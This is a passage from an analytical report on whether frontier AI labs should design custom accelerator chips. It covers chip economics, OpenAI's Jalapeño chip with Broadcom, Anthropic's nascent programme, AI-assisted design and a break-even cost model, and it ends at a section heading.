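# Should a frontier AI developer build its own chips or fund a separate chip company?

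## The chips, the companies and the choices open to a lab

Frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Computing is their largest expense. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that chips and the time spent running them take up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Nearly all of this computing happens on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia designs most of the world's supply.

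A lab can accept that and buy Nvidia's chips, design its own chip, or put money and orders into a chip company that it does not fully own. The lab gains from the second or third option only if the new chip gives it cheaper or more plentiful computing than it could have bought anyway, by enough to justify the money, years and engineers spent on it. A separate question is who controls the chip and who profits from it. A chip can lower a lab's costs while most of the profit goes to other people, such as the shareholders of an outside supplier, who may include the lab's own executives. Who profits matters more at OpenAI than at most companies, because a nonprofit parent controls it and must use that control for a charitable purpose.

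### What an accelerator does

An AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying grids of these weights with grids of numbers that represent the input. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a sequence of such matrix multiplications with a few simpler operations in between. An ordinary processor can do any kind of calculation but does relatively few at once. An accelerator gives up some of that flexibility to fit thousands of small arithmetic units that work side by side. According to figures Peake cites, Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU) ran neural networks at 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times the energy efficiency.

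Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. They are merchant chips, meaning Nvidia sells them on the open market, as AMD does with its own GPUs. A custom chip, also called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is one that a company develops for its own workloads. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium both began that way. The distinction is now less clear, because Google and Amazon rent these chips to other companies and Google has started to sell some outright.

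Labs use accelerators both to train models and to run them. In training, the computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's weights a little after each batch until the model predicts well. In inference, the finished model answers users. Training handles many passages at once, so it is usually limited by the speed of the arithmetic. During inference, a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for every token, so memory speed is often the limit. A provider can reduce this problem by answering many users in one batch.

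A chip built only for inference can leave out what only training needs, which is much of the technical case for a custom design. The benefit depends on how much of a lab's computing goes to inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers, which is the part an inference-only chip would affect.

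The number of chips matters as well as their speed. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, citing an analysis by Epoch AI, attributes about 40% of the growth in computing used for training to larger numbers of chips, about 27% to faster chips, and the rest to longer training runs. So a lab might do well with mediocre chips if it could get enough of them.

### From design to data centre

Engineers begin a chip by designing its architecture. They decide how many arithmetic units it will have, how precise its numbers will be, how much memory will sit close by and how one chip will pass data to the next. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have their own accelerator architectures. The next stage is physical design, in which engineers turn the architecture into an exact layout of transistors and wires and check that it will work. A lab with a small chip team can leave much of this to a design partner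 such as Broadcom, which also manages production. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out. The development cost is the one-off expense of designing and testing the chip and preparing it for production, and a company pays it in full whether it makes a thousand chips or a million.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's AI chips in its factories, or foundries, according to Epoch AI, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC depends on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that etch the finest features with extreme ultraviolet light. The main exception to the reliance on TSMC is Huawei, whose chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Samsung also runs foundries, and *Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip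 beyond Nvidia* (Li, 2026) reports that Anthropic has held talks with Samsung about making a chip. Still, most labs that stopped using Nvidia's chips would continue to depend on TSMC.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit right beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive component, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production as of late 2025. TSMC joins the memory and the processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The usual version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers together spent roughly $53 billion on processors, memory, packaging and boards in 2025.

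That sum excludes the equipment and buildings the chips need. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the servers, Nvidia and Broadcom sell the networking that connects them, and the servers need a building with power and cooling. An AI data centre typically draws about twice the combined power rating of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Careful buyers therefore compare total cost of ownership, which is the purchase price plus power, cooling, networking, buildings and upkeep over the chip's working life. The purchase price alone can be very misleading. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

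A chip also needs software, including compilers and libraries that translate a model into instructions the chip can run. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades developing its own set, CUDA, and many AI engineers learned to program using it. A lab with a new chip has to write equivalent software, or its models will run slowly even on good hardware.

### How the market divides

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to mean much. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

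Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* ranks five chip designers by H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the five designers' total. Google shipped 976,000 (about 22%), AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000 (around 5% each), and Huawei 132,000 (3%). These estimates are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's own data span a factor of about two, and Amazon's figures are the least certain. Errors of that size could reverse the order of AMD and Amazon, but not that of Nvidia and Google.

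Google has grown since late 2025. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's total. Google may be catching up with Nvidia, but the computing capacity that the whole industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that pace held, Google needed to double its late-2025 figure by the third quarter of 2026 just to keep its share.

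Designing chips and owning them are different businesses. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use.

### Five routes to a chip

The simplest option is to buy chips from a merchant supplier such as Nvidia or AMD. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned Nvidia chips equivalent to 1.84 million H100s, and AMD chips equivalent to about a quarter of that. OpenAI mostly does this indirectly, by renting data centres full of Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and the rent it pays includes Nvidia's profit.

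A lab can instead rent custom chips from the cloud company that designed them. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025, measured by power, and that a single Amazon campus in Indiana held some 700,000 of them. Renting spares the lab the cost of developing a chip, but the cloud companies want long-term commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google and $110.0 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity.

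OpenAI is the current example of a lab that designs a chip in-house with a design partner. In its plan with Broadcom (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI designs the accelerators, while Broadcom helps develop them and supplies the networking. They plan to have 10 gigawatts of racks in place by the end of 2029, roughly five times the power that OpenAI's entire fleet drew at the end of 2025 (about 1.9 gigawatts). Broadcom had begun shipping the first chip, Jalapeño, by September 2026 (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

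A looser arrangement is for the lab to help an outside chip company grow through orders, loans or share purchases. OpenAI has done this with Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips now run some of OpenAI's inference. In return for orders, the supplier often grants the lab a warrant, which is a right to buy the supplier's shares at a fixed price. A separate chip firm counts as an affiliated chip company if it has close enough ties to a lab through shares, loans, a common owner or one dominant contract.

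Other labs can use a chip unit that belongs to a parent or sister company. Google DeepMind has done this for years, training its Gemini models on TPUs that Google designs. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs made up about three-quarters of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025, with Nvidia chips supplying the rest. DeepMind has to share Google's chips with search, advertising and outside cloud customers, and its share of the working fleet was probably between a third and two-thirds.

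In practice, labs combine these routes. OpenAI has deals with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras, and in October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported, citing one unnamed person, that it also plans to buy TPUs. Anthropic has started to hire its own chip team, which *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes as a response to a shortage of processors. *Anthropic to develop custom AI chips for Claude* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the company will keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Meta also has custom chips, which were few in 2025 but are now shipping in growing numbers, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

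The table shows the routes of five labs as of December 2026, next to Epoch AI's central estimates of the computing power each had in use a year earlier.

| Lab | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Owner of most of the hardware | Routes as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud companies | Merchant chips (Nvidia, AMD); own chip with Broadcom; outside chip company (Cerebras); Google TPUs planned |
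| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent | Parent's chip unit (TPUs); Google also owns Nvidia GPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud companies | Cloud companies' custom chips (Trainium, TPUs); merchant chips (Nvidia, AMD); own chip at an early stage |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent | Merchant chips (Nvidia, AMD); parent's custom chips, made with Broadcom |
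| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX, its parent | Merchant chips (Nvidia) |

The ranges behind these numbers are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more computing than OpenAI. Some companies also rent computing to their competitors. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with its own lab. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents out.

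## How a lab designs its own chip: the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes

OpenAI has taken one chip, Jalapeño, from an idea to working hardware, and enough is public to follow most of the steps. Anthropic confirmed only in August 2026 that it would design a chip, and it is still hiring people to do it. OpenAI's chip is for inference, and Anthropic's probably will be too.

OpenAI began hiring chip engineers in the middle of 2024. Their leader, Richard Ho, had helped build several generations of Google's TPU and co-founded a company that made tools for checking chip designs, according to Optica's speaker biography *Richard Ho*. Broadcom joined at about the same time. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that the two companies had been working together for over 18 months.

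### The agreement with Broadcom

On 13 October 2025, about a month before tape-out, OpenAI and Broadcom announced their plan for 10 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2029. According to OpenAI, they already had long-standing agreements to develop and supply the chip. They added a term sheet, an outline of terms that usually precedes a full contract, under which Broadcom would start installing racks in the second half of 2026. Neither company invested in the other or granted it shares, which Fortune (2025) contrasts with OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD.

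On its June 2026 earnings call, Broadcom described a firmer commitment to part of the plan, a contractual one to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, about an eighth of the total (excerpted in Moomoo, 2026).

### From workload to architecture

A chip project starts with a study of the workload. As a model answers real users, engineers record how long the prompts and answers are, how much data moves, and where the hardware sits idle. OpenAI could use data from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and the service it sells to software developers. It had an architecture concept by late 2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report from the engineering conference where OpenAI presented the chip.

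The lab is the natural choice to do the workload study because it knows its models better than any design partner does. But models change, and a chip reaches users in large numbers two or three years after the study. A design that suited the models of 2024 could suit those of 2027 poorly.

Co-design means developing a chip together with the software it will run. One reason to do this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), is that an off-the-shelf accelerator may have slightly more or less memory than a model needs. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is a better example of what a lab can gain.

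A model with a trillion weights, each stored in four bits, fills about half a terabyte. The chip rereads those weights for every token, so its reading speed limits how fast it can generate text for one user. One Jalapeño chip can read up to 15.4 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calculates that a rack of 128 chips could read the whole model more than 2,000 times a second, which would allow a single user more than 2,000 tokens a second.

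Real systems are much slower than that. The fastest speed OpenAI has reported for Kimi K2.5, an open model of about this size, is 694 tokens a second for one user. Much of the difference is time spent waiting for data to travel between the memory, the arithmetic units and the other chips, and more bandwidth would not remove those waits. OpenAI's engineers therefore divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own portion of memory, and added a separate fast network for combining the slices' results. The weights and the KV cache, the model's working record of the conversation so far, stay in the slices that use them.

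The team also had to balance arithmetic against memory bandwidth. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on memory bandwidth, and some operators use separate groups of chips for the two jobs. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI did not do this because a fixed split would often leave one group idle. The ratio of reading to writing changes during the day, and it has shifted over the years as people moved from chatbots to agents. Every Jalapeño chip does both jobs and powers down parts when it does not need them.

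Jalapeño's design gives up training. The chip does 4-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, but Tom's Hardware notes that 4-bit numbers may not be precise enough to train a model. OpenAI is considering a training chip, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), but for now it needs Nvidia for training.

It is less clear how much the design depended on OpenAI's knowledge of its own models. According to CRN, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that a chip optimised for a company's particular workloads will beat any GPU. Shan and colleagues disagree that Jalapeño is such a chip and consider it a general inference chip. The evidence favours them, since it performs well on two models that OpenAI did not make. OpenAI reports an even larger lead on its own frontier models but has published no figures for them. A general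 design lowers the risk that a change in model architecture will make the chip useless. It also means another lab with a good team might get similar results.

### Verification and tape-out

Engineers next write the design in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what each part of the chip does on every clock cycle. They then verify the design. They can simulate the chip in software, or load the design onto an FPGA, a chip that can imitate other chips and gives more detailed measurements. A third method, formal verification, checks the design under every combination of operating conditions, while simulation covers only the cases engineers thought to test.

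Verification takes so much effort because mistakes become expensive to fix after tape-out. Engineers can fix a mistake before then by changing code, but afterwards the foundry may have to make a new version of the chip, which takes months.

OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom contributed most to the physical design, which includes timing closure. In timing closure, engineers adjust the layout until every signal arrives within one tick of the clock. Coding and layout overlapped at OpenAI, and the team kept making major changes to the code until the day they froze it.

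Jalapeño taped out in November 2025. When the companies unveiled the chip on 24 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed to be a record for an advanced high-performance chip. ServeTheHome counts the nine months from the first RTL code, so from about February 2025, when the architecture concept already existed. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast. OpenAI also wrote "from design to production in nine months" in its announcement, which is misleading because a chip at tape-out is a long way from production.

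### First samples and software

TSMC makes Jalapeño's processor on its 3-nanometre process. The processor is a single piece of silicon about as large as a chipmaking machine can print at once, and larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. OpenAI therefore designed the chip so that it can still be used with faulty cores and memory channels switched off.

Accounts differ on when the first samples came back. OpenAI's Hot Chips timeline shows Codex running on the chip in early 2026, while Shan and colleagues count only three months of work on real silicon by late August. By the June unveiling, the samples were running one of OpenAI's coding models in the lab at the intended speed and power. All results published so far come from this first version, called A0. A revised version, B0, was already in the factory in August, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt.

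OpenAI also had to write the chip's software. Each operation in a model needs a kernel, a program written for that specific hardware, and some of OpenAI's run to about 3,000 lines. Kernels for Jalapeño are hard to write because its cores fetch data from memory in advance, and if a kernel doesn't set up these fetches well, the arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives.

TechInsights' independent commentary, *OpenAI Jalapeño*, identifies immature software as the chip's weak point. Shan and colleagues say the software is already proven, partly because OpenAI got three open models running fast within two months. TechInsights' caution seems better founded for now, because OpenAI was still working on the software in August and serving millions of people with varied requests is harder than running three models in a lab.

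### The August 2026 results

OpenAI published its first measurements at Hot Chips on 25 August, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Most attention went to the claim that Jalapeño does up to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's systems. That figure comes from a comparison with Nvidia's GB200 on GPT-OSS 120B, the smallest of the three models tested. For the two larger models, OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the newer GB300, and the lead was smaller.

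| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's work per watt, relative to Nvidia | Time to finish a request (Jalapeño / Nvidia) | Fastest output for one user, in tokens per second (Jalapeño / Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

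The tests used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Work per watt is the number of tokens processed per second at the busiest setting, divided by the chip's rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, the GB200 at 1,200 and the GB300 at 1,400. Multiplying the results by those ratings gives the work done per chip, which is higher for the GB300 by about 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI would need more Jalapeños than GB300s to do the same work, but the Jalapeños would use less electricity. That trade is sensible if OpenAI's main shortage is power for its data centres, as Shan and colleagues believe.

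A chip's rated power also excludes the ordinary processors, switches and cooling around it. A Jalapeño rack and the rack of host computers beside it draw roughly 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1,250 watts per chip. Counting this extra power probably does not change the ranking. Shan and colleagues compared output per megawatt of all the power a site draws, and Jalapeño still beat Nvidia's Blackwell generation (including the GB200 and GB300) in almost every case.

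OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño did 54 to 104 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's system at Nvidia's best previous response speed. Those ratios are correct but easy to misread, because they compare the two systems at the Nvidia system's fastest setting for a single user. Few operators would use that setting, at which the Nvidia system does very little total work.

The main comparison had both chips produce one token at a time. Operators often save a lot of time by having a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass. When the GB300 used this method on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. Jalapeño should also benefit from the method once OpenAI adds it.

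A more important omission from OpenAI's comparison is Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows Blackwell. Rubin uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño and was starting to reach customers in August, so it will be Jalapeño's main competitor. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with Rubin, using Rubin results from July, and found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt. The software for both chips was immature, and either chip could improve a good deal before Jalapeño arrives in volume.

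The other omission is agents. An agent works through many steps and has to keep track of a long history, which strains parts of the system that a single question and answer barely use. SemiAnalysis has a benchmark for such work, AgentX, but OpenAI had shown no results from it. OpenAI designed the chip particularly with agents in mind, so AgentX would be the most informative test of its value.

OpenAI supplied the numbers, but SemiAnalysis staff watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models scored as well on a set of mathematics problems as they do on Nvidia chips. The results are therefore good evidence that Jalapeño is an efficient inference chip, but weaker evidence of how it will perform in daily service.

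### Getting the chip into data centres

Once a sample chip works, OpenAI still has to deploy the design in large numbers. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, helps design and build the boards and racks. Broadcom supplies the network, which can connect up to 2,048 chips in 16 racks. Microsoft and other partners provide the data centres. OpenAI also has to show that the chips keep working for months under load, and Shan and colleagues expect it to gather reliability data with its partners through January 2027.

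Apparently no one had publicly reported by early December 2026 that Jalapeño had started serving customers. OpenAI said in August that it planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Broadcom shipped chips over the summer, but OpenAI still had only engineering samples in late August, so those shipments don't show that deployment had begun. OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). It has no plans to sell the chip to others, because Ho expects OpenAI to need all it can get.

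Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. The 1.3 gigawatts due in 2027 would take about a million chips, and most production is scheduled for near the end of that year. Tan expects OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. If all that happens on time, less than 4 of the 10 gigawatts would remain for 2029.

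Delays could easily come from outside the chip programme. Tan told analysts that memory shortages and unfinished buildings can delay the use of chips that Broadcom has already shipped, and that this is partly why the company's forecast is cautious.

### Anthropic's programme

Rumours that Anthropic wanted its own chip emerged in April 2026, and reports of its talks with Samsung followed by early July. On 5 August, a spokesperson confirmed the plan to Business Insider and said Anthropic would design the chip and its future models together. The company was then recruiting chip designers and verification specialists. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes the processor as an inference chip.

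Anthropic hopes its own models will help make up for its late start. SiliconANGLE describes an Anthropic job advertisement for work on simulations in which Claude would learn to test chip designs, with an emphasis on formal verification. This is a reasonable place to begin, because software can automatically check whether Claude has found a real fault, and models learn more easily from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic has also been promoting Claude's chip design skills to potential investors in its share offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. Anthropic has an obvious reason to present those skills favourably as it prepares to sell shares, and it has not yet shown a finished chip.

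OpenAI's schedule gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic might take. OpenAI needed about 16 months from first hires to tape-out and expected about 13 more before the first deployment. If Anthropic's team began forming in the summer of 2026 and kept the same pace, it would tape out around the end of 2027 and deploy its first chips around the start of 2029. Meanwhile, Anthropic will depend on other companies' designs. Broadcom alone expects to supply it with 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 and perhaps another 10 in 2028. Anthropic's own chip will therefore be a small part of its computing for years, even if everything goes well.

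### How much time AI saves

OpenAI used its models throughout Jalapeño's design. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Ho describing how engineers started hundreds of AI agents that worked overnight on verification, timing and reducing circuit area. The agents read the logs, looked for the cause of each problem, changed the settings and tried again. They took over repetitive work that normally occupies large teams for months, while people still chose the architecture.

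AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10% and that of another arithmetic unit by 8%, leaving room for more of these circuits. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models had found in a short time what would have taken human designers weeks, but he did not think any of the improvements were beyond them.

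It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the nine-month schedule. Futurum, an analyst firm, considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a chip of this kind. Jalapeño took about a year by that measure, since its architecture concept dates from late 2024. That suggests the project saved six to twelve months, but AI was not the only cause. Ho's team had designed chips before at Google, and Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging and networking the chip needed. No one has designed the same chip without AI for comparison, and Brockman spoke of AI saving weeks.

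The second chip may be a better test. In StatementDog's transcript of Broadcom's September earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Tan said it was approaching tape-out, less than a year after the first. But the teams may have started it before they finished Jalapeño, so the gap between the two tape-outs does not show how long the design took.

AI may matter more for software. OpenAI's models wrote kernels for parts of GPT-OSS that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. They also wrote kernels for a method used in DeepSeek's model that OpenAI had never implemented on the chip. Shan and colleagues saw output more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. Software is a common reason new chips disappoint, so a lab whose models can write kernels well has an advantage that earlier chip projects lacked.

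Several steps still take about as long as before. AI does not speed up production at TSMC or add memory and packaging capacity. It cannot shorten a test of whether a chip still works after several months, and data centres still have to be finished. Nvidia's Rubin taped out only a month before Jalapeño, yet it was starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only samples. Nvidia's experience and existing supply chain seem to have mattered more at this stage than OpenAI's quick design work.

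Jalapeño will have taken about three and a half years, from the first hires in mid-2024 to large-scale production in late 2027. If AI and everything else that sped up the design saved nine months, they shortened the project by less than a fifth, from a little over four years. A lab that starts a chip programme today can expect to design its chip faster than it could have a few years ago, but it still has to forecast its computing needs about three years ahead.

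## When a custom chip makes computing cheaper

To judge whether a custom chip saves money, a lab has to compare the chip's development cost and total cost of ownership with the cost of the best chip the lab could have bought. It also has to account for the hours when either chip is idle.

### What a unit of computing costs

Epoch AI has modelled a typical data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large US cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 racks. It costs about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The other 40% covers the building, electricity, cooling and everything else.

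Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that a single GB200 chip costs its owner $1.84 an hour, or about $64,000 over four years. The owner pays most of this whether or not the chip is in use, so a GB200 that is in use half the time costs nearly $3.70 per useful hour.

Most of the price of an Nvidia chip is profit margin. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a gross margin of about 80% on the B200, the GPU inside those racks. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so this implies a price of around $32,000. Of the $6,400 production cost, $2,900 is for memory and $1,100 is for packaging. The processor accounts for less than 15% of the production cost, so a lab that designs a leaner one saves very little on manufacturing.

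Memory is also the component whose cost is growing fastest. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, including about $2 million of memory. That is 26% of the total, compared with 9% for the previous generation of racks. A custom chip needs the same kind of memory from the same three manufacturers.

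| Part of the cost | What a custom chip can change |
|---|---|
| Seller's margin | The lab pays a design partner's margin instead of Nvidia's |
| Processor | The lab can leave out circuits it does not need, but the processor is a small part of the cost |
| Memory and packaging | Very little, unless the design needs less memory |
| Networking | The lab can avoid Nvidia's margin on switches and cables |
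| Power, cooling and buildings | These costs fall if the chip does more work per watt |
| Idle time | This often gets worse, because a specialised chip has fewer uses |

### Nvidia's margin and Broadcom's

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which means it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. It expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

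A lab that designs a chip with Broadcom pays Broadcom's margin on it instead of Nvidia's. Broadcom (2026) reported a gross margin of 69% for the quarter to 2 August, or 75% before acquisition charges and employees' share awards. Its software business, which has a margin of 94%, helps bring that figure up to Nvidia's level. The chip business alone probably had a gross margin of 67%. StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call gives 76%, but it also gives the chip business operating expenses of 6% of revenue and an operating profit of 61%, which add up to 67%.

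Custom accelerators probably earn Broadcom less than that average. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, told investors that these chips and the memory in them were lowering the company's margin, which she forecast at 73% for the next quarter. If the software margin stays at 94%, the forecast implies a margin of roughly 60% on the extra chips Broadcom expected to sell, most of which are custom accelerators. At 60%, the price is two and a half times the production cost.

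If a custom chip cost $6,400 to make, as a B200 does, and sold at a 60% margin, the lab would pay $16,000, half the B200's price. This is consistent with Hock Tan's statement on the same call that labs can run frontier models on custom chips at half the cost of a GPU, but Tan is selling those chips and did not explain the figure.

Halving the cost of the chip would not halve the cost of computing. In Epoch AI's model, the total cost would fall by 30% if the whole server cost half as much and everything else stayed the same. The saving would be larger if the chip also did more work per watt, as Jalapeño did in OpenAI's August tests, because the lab would then need less power and fewer buildings.

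### The break-even volume

The lab has to recover its development cost from these savings. In February 2025, Reuters reported estimates from people in the chip industry that designing one version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million, and that software and supporting hardware could double that. Broadcom's accounts suggest that $1 billion is a fairly cautious figure. Its chip business had operating expenses of $1.2 billion in the August quarter, which covered accelerators for six customers and all its other chips. This figure excludes employees' share awards and the customers' own spending.

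F is the development cost, Tm is the lifetime cost of owning one merchant chip, and Tc is the lifetime cost of owning one custom chip. The ratio r is the work one custom chip does relative to one merchant chip, so r is 0.7 if the custom chip does 70% as much.

To replace N merchant chips, the lab needs N / r custom chips. It would have spent N × Tm on the merchant chips. With its own chip it spends F + (N / r) × Tc, and it breaks even when the two sums are equal:

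N × Tm = F + (N / r) × Tc

Solving for N gives the break-even volume, counted in merchant chips:

N = F / (Tm − Tc / r)

The part in brackets is what the lab saves each time it replaces a merchant chip.

Suppose F = $1 billion, Tm = $50,000, Tc = $25,000 and r = 0.7. Each custom chip costs half as much as a merchant chip, but the lab needs about 1.43 custom chips, costing $35,714, to replace one merchant chip. The lab therefore saves $14,286 for each merchant chip it replaces and breaks even at N = 70,000, where it needs 100,000 custom chips and either option costs $3.5 billion in total.

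These round numbers are fairly close to published estimates. A GB200 costs about $64,000 over four years, as above. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that a TPUv7 (Ironwood) costs Google $1.03 an hour, or about $36,000 over the same period.

A frontier lab uses far more than 70,000 chips. OpenAI's planned deployment for 2027 would need about a million Jalapeño chips, so a development cost of $1 billion would add only $1,000 to each. At that scale, the saving per chip matters much more than the development cost. If Tc / r is higher than Tm, the lab loses money on every chip it deploys, and a larger order increases the loss.

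### When a better merchant chip arrives first

A lab designs its chip about three years before it can deploy it in volume, so it has to compare the chip with what Nvidia will be selling when the chip is ready. If Nvidia has by then released a chip that does the same work for half the cost, work that used to cost $50,000 on a merchant chip would cost $25,000, but it would still cost $35,714 on the custom chip. The lab would lose $10,714 for every old merchant chip's worth of work it moved to the custom chip, so the project would never break even. The lab's cheapest option would be to cancel the custom chip and buy Nvidia's, even though it would already have spent most of the $1 billion and could not get it back.

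Nvidia can make improvements of that size in one generation. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour, almost twice as much as a GB200, but it generated text at between a third and two-thirds of the GB200's cost per token. The savings were largest when each user received text quickly. Even the smallest of these improvements would reduce Tm to about $33,000, which would overturn the example's result. However, the Rubin results come from one older model on a pre-production rack at CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia is an investor, and Ibarra and colleagues had not checked them independently.

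Merchant chips also become cheaper to use after the buyer has installed them, because their software improves. At 200 tokens a second per user, Rubin's cost per token was a fifth of a GB200's with 2025 software, but a third of a GB200's with software from July 2026. This implies that about a year of software work cut the GB200's cost per token by about 40%. A lab's forecast of Tm therefore has to allow for better software as well as new hardware.

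### Idle time and software

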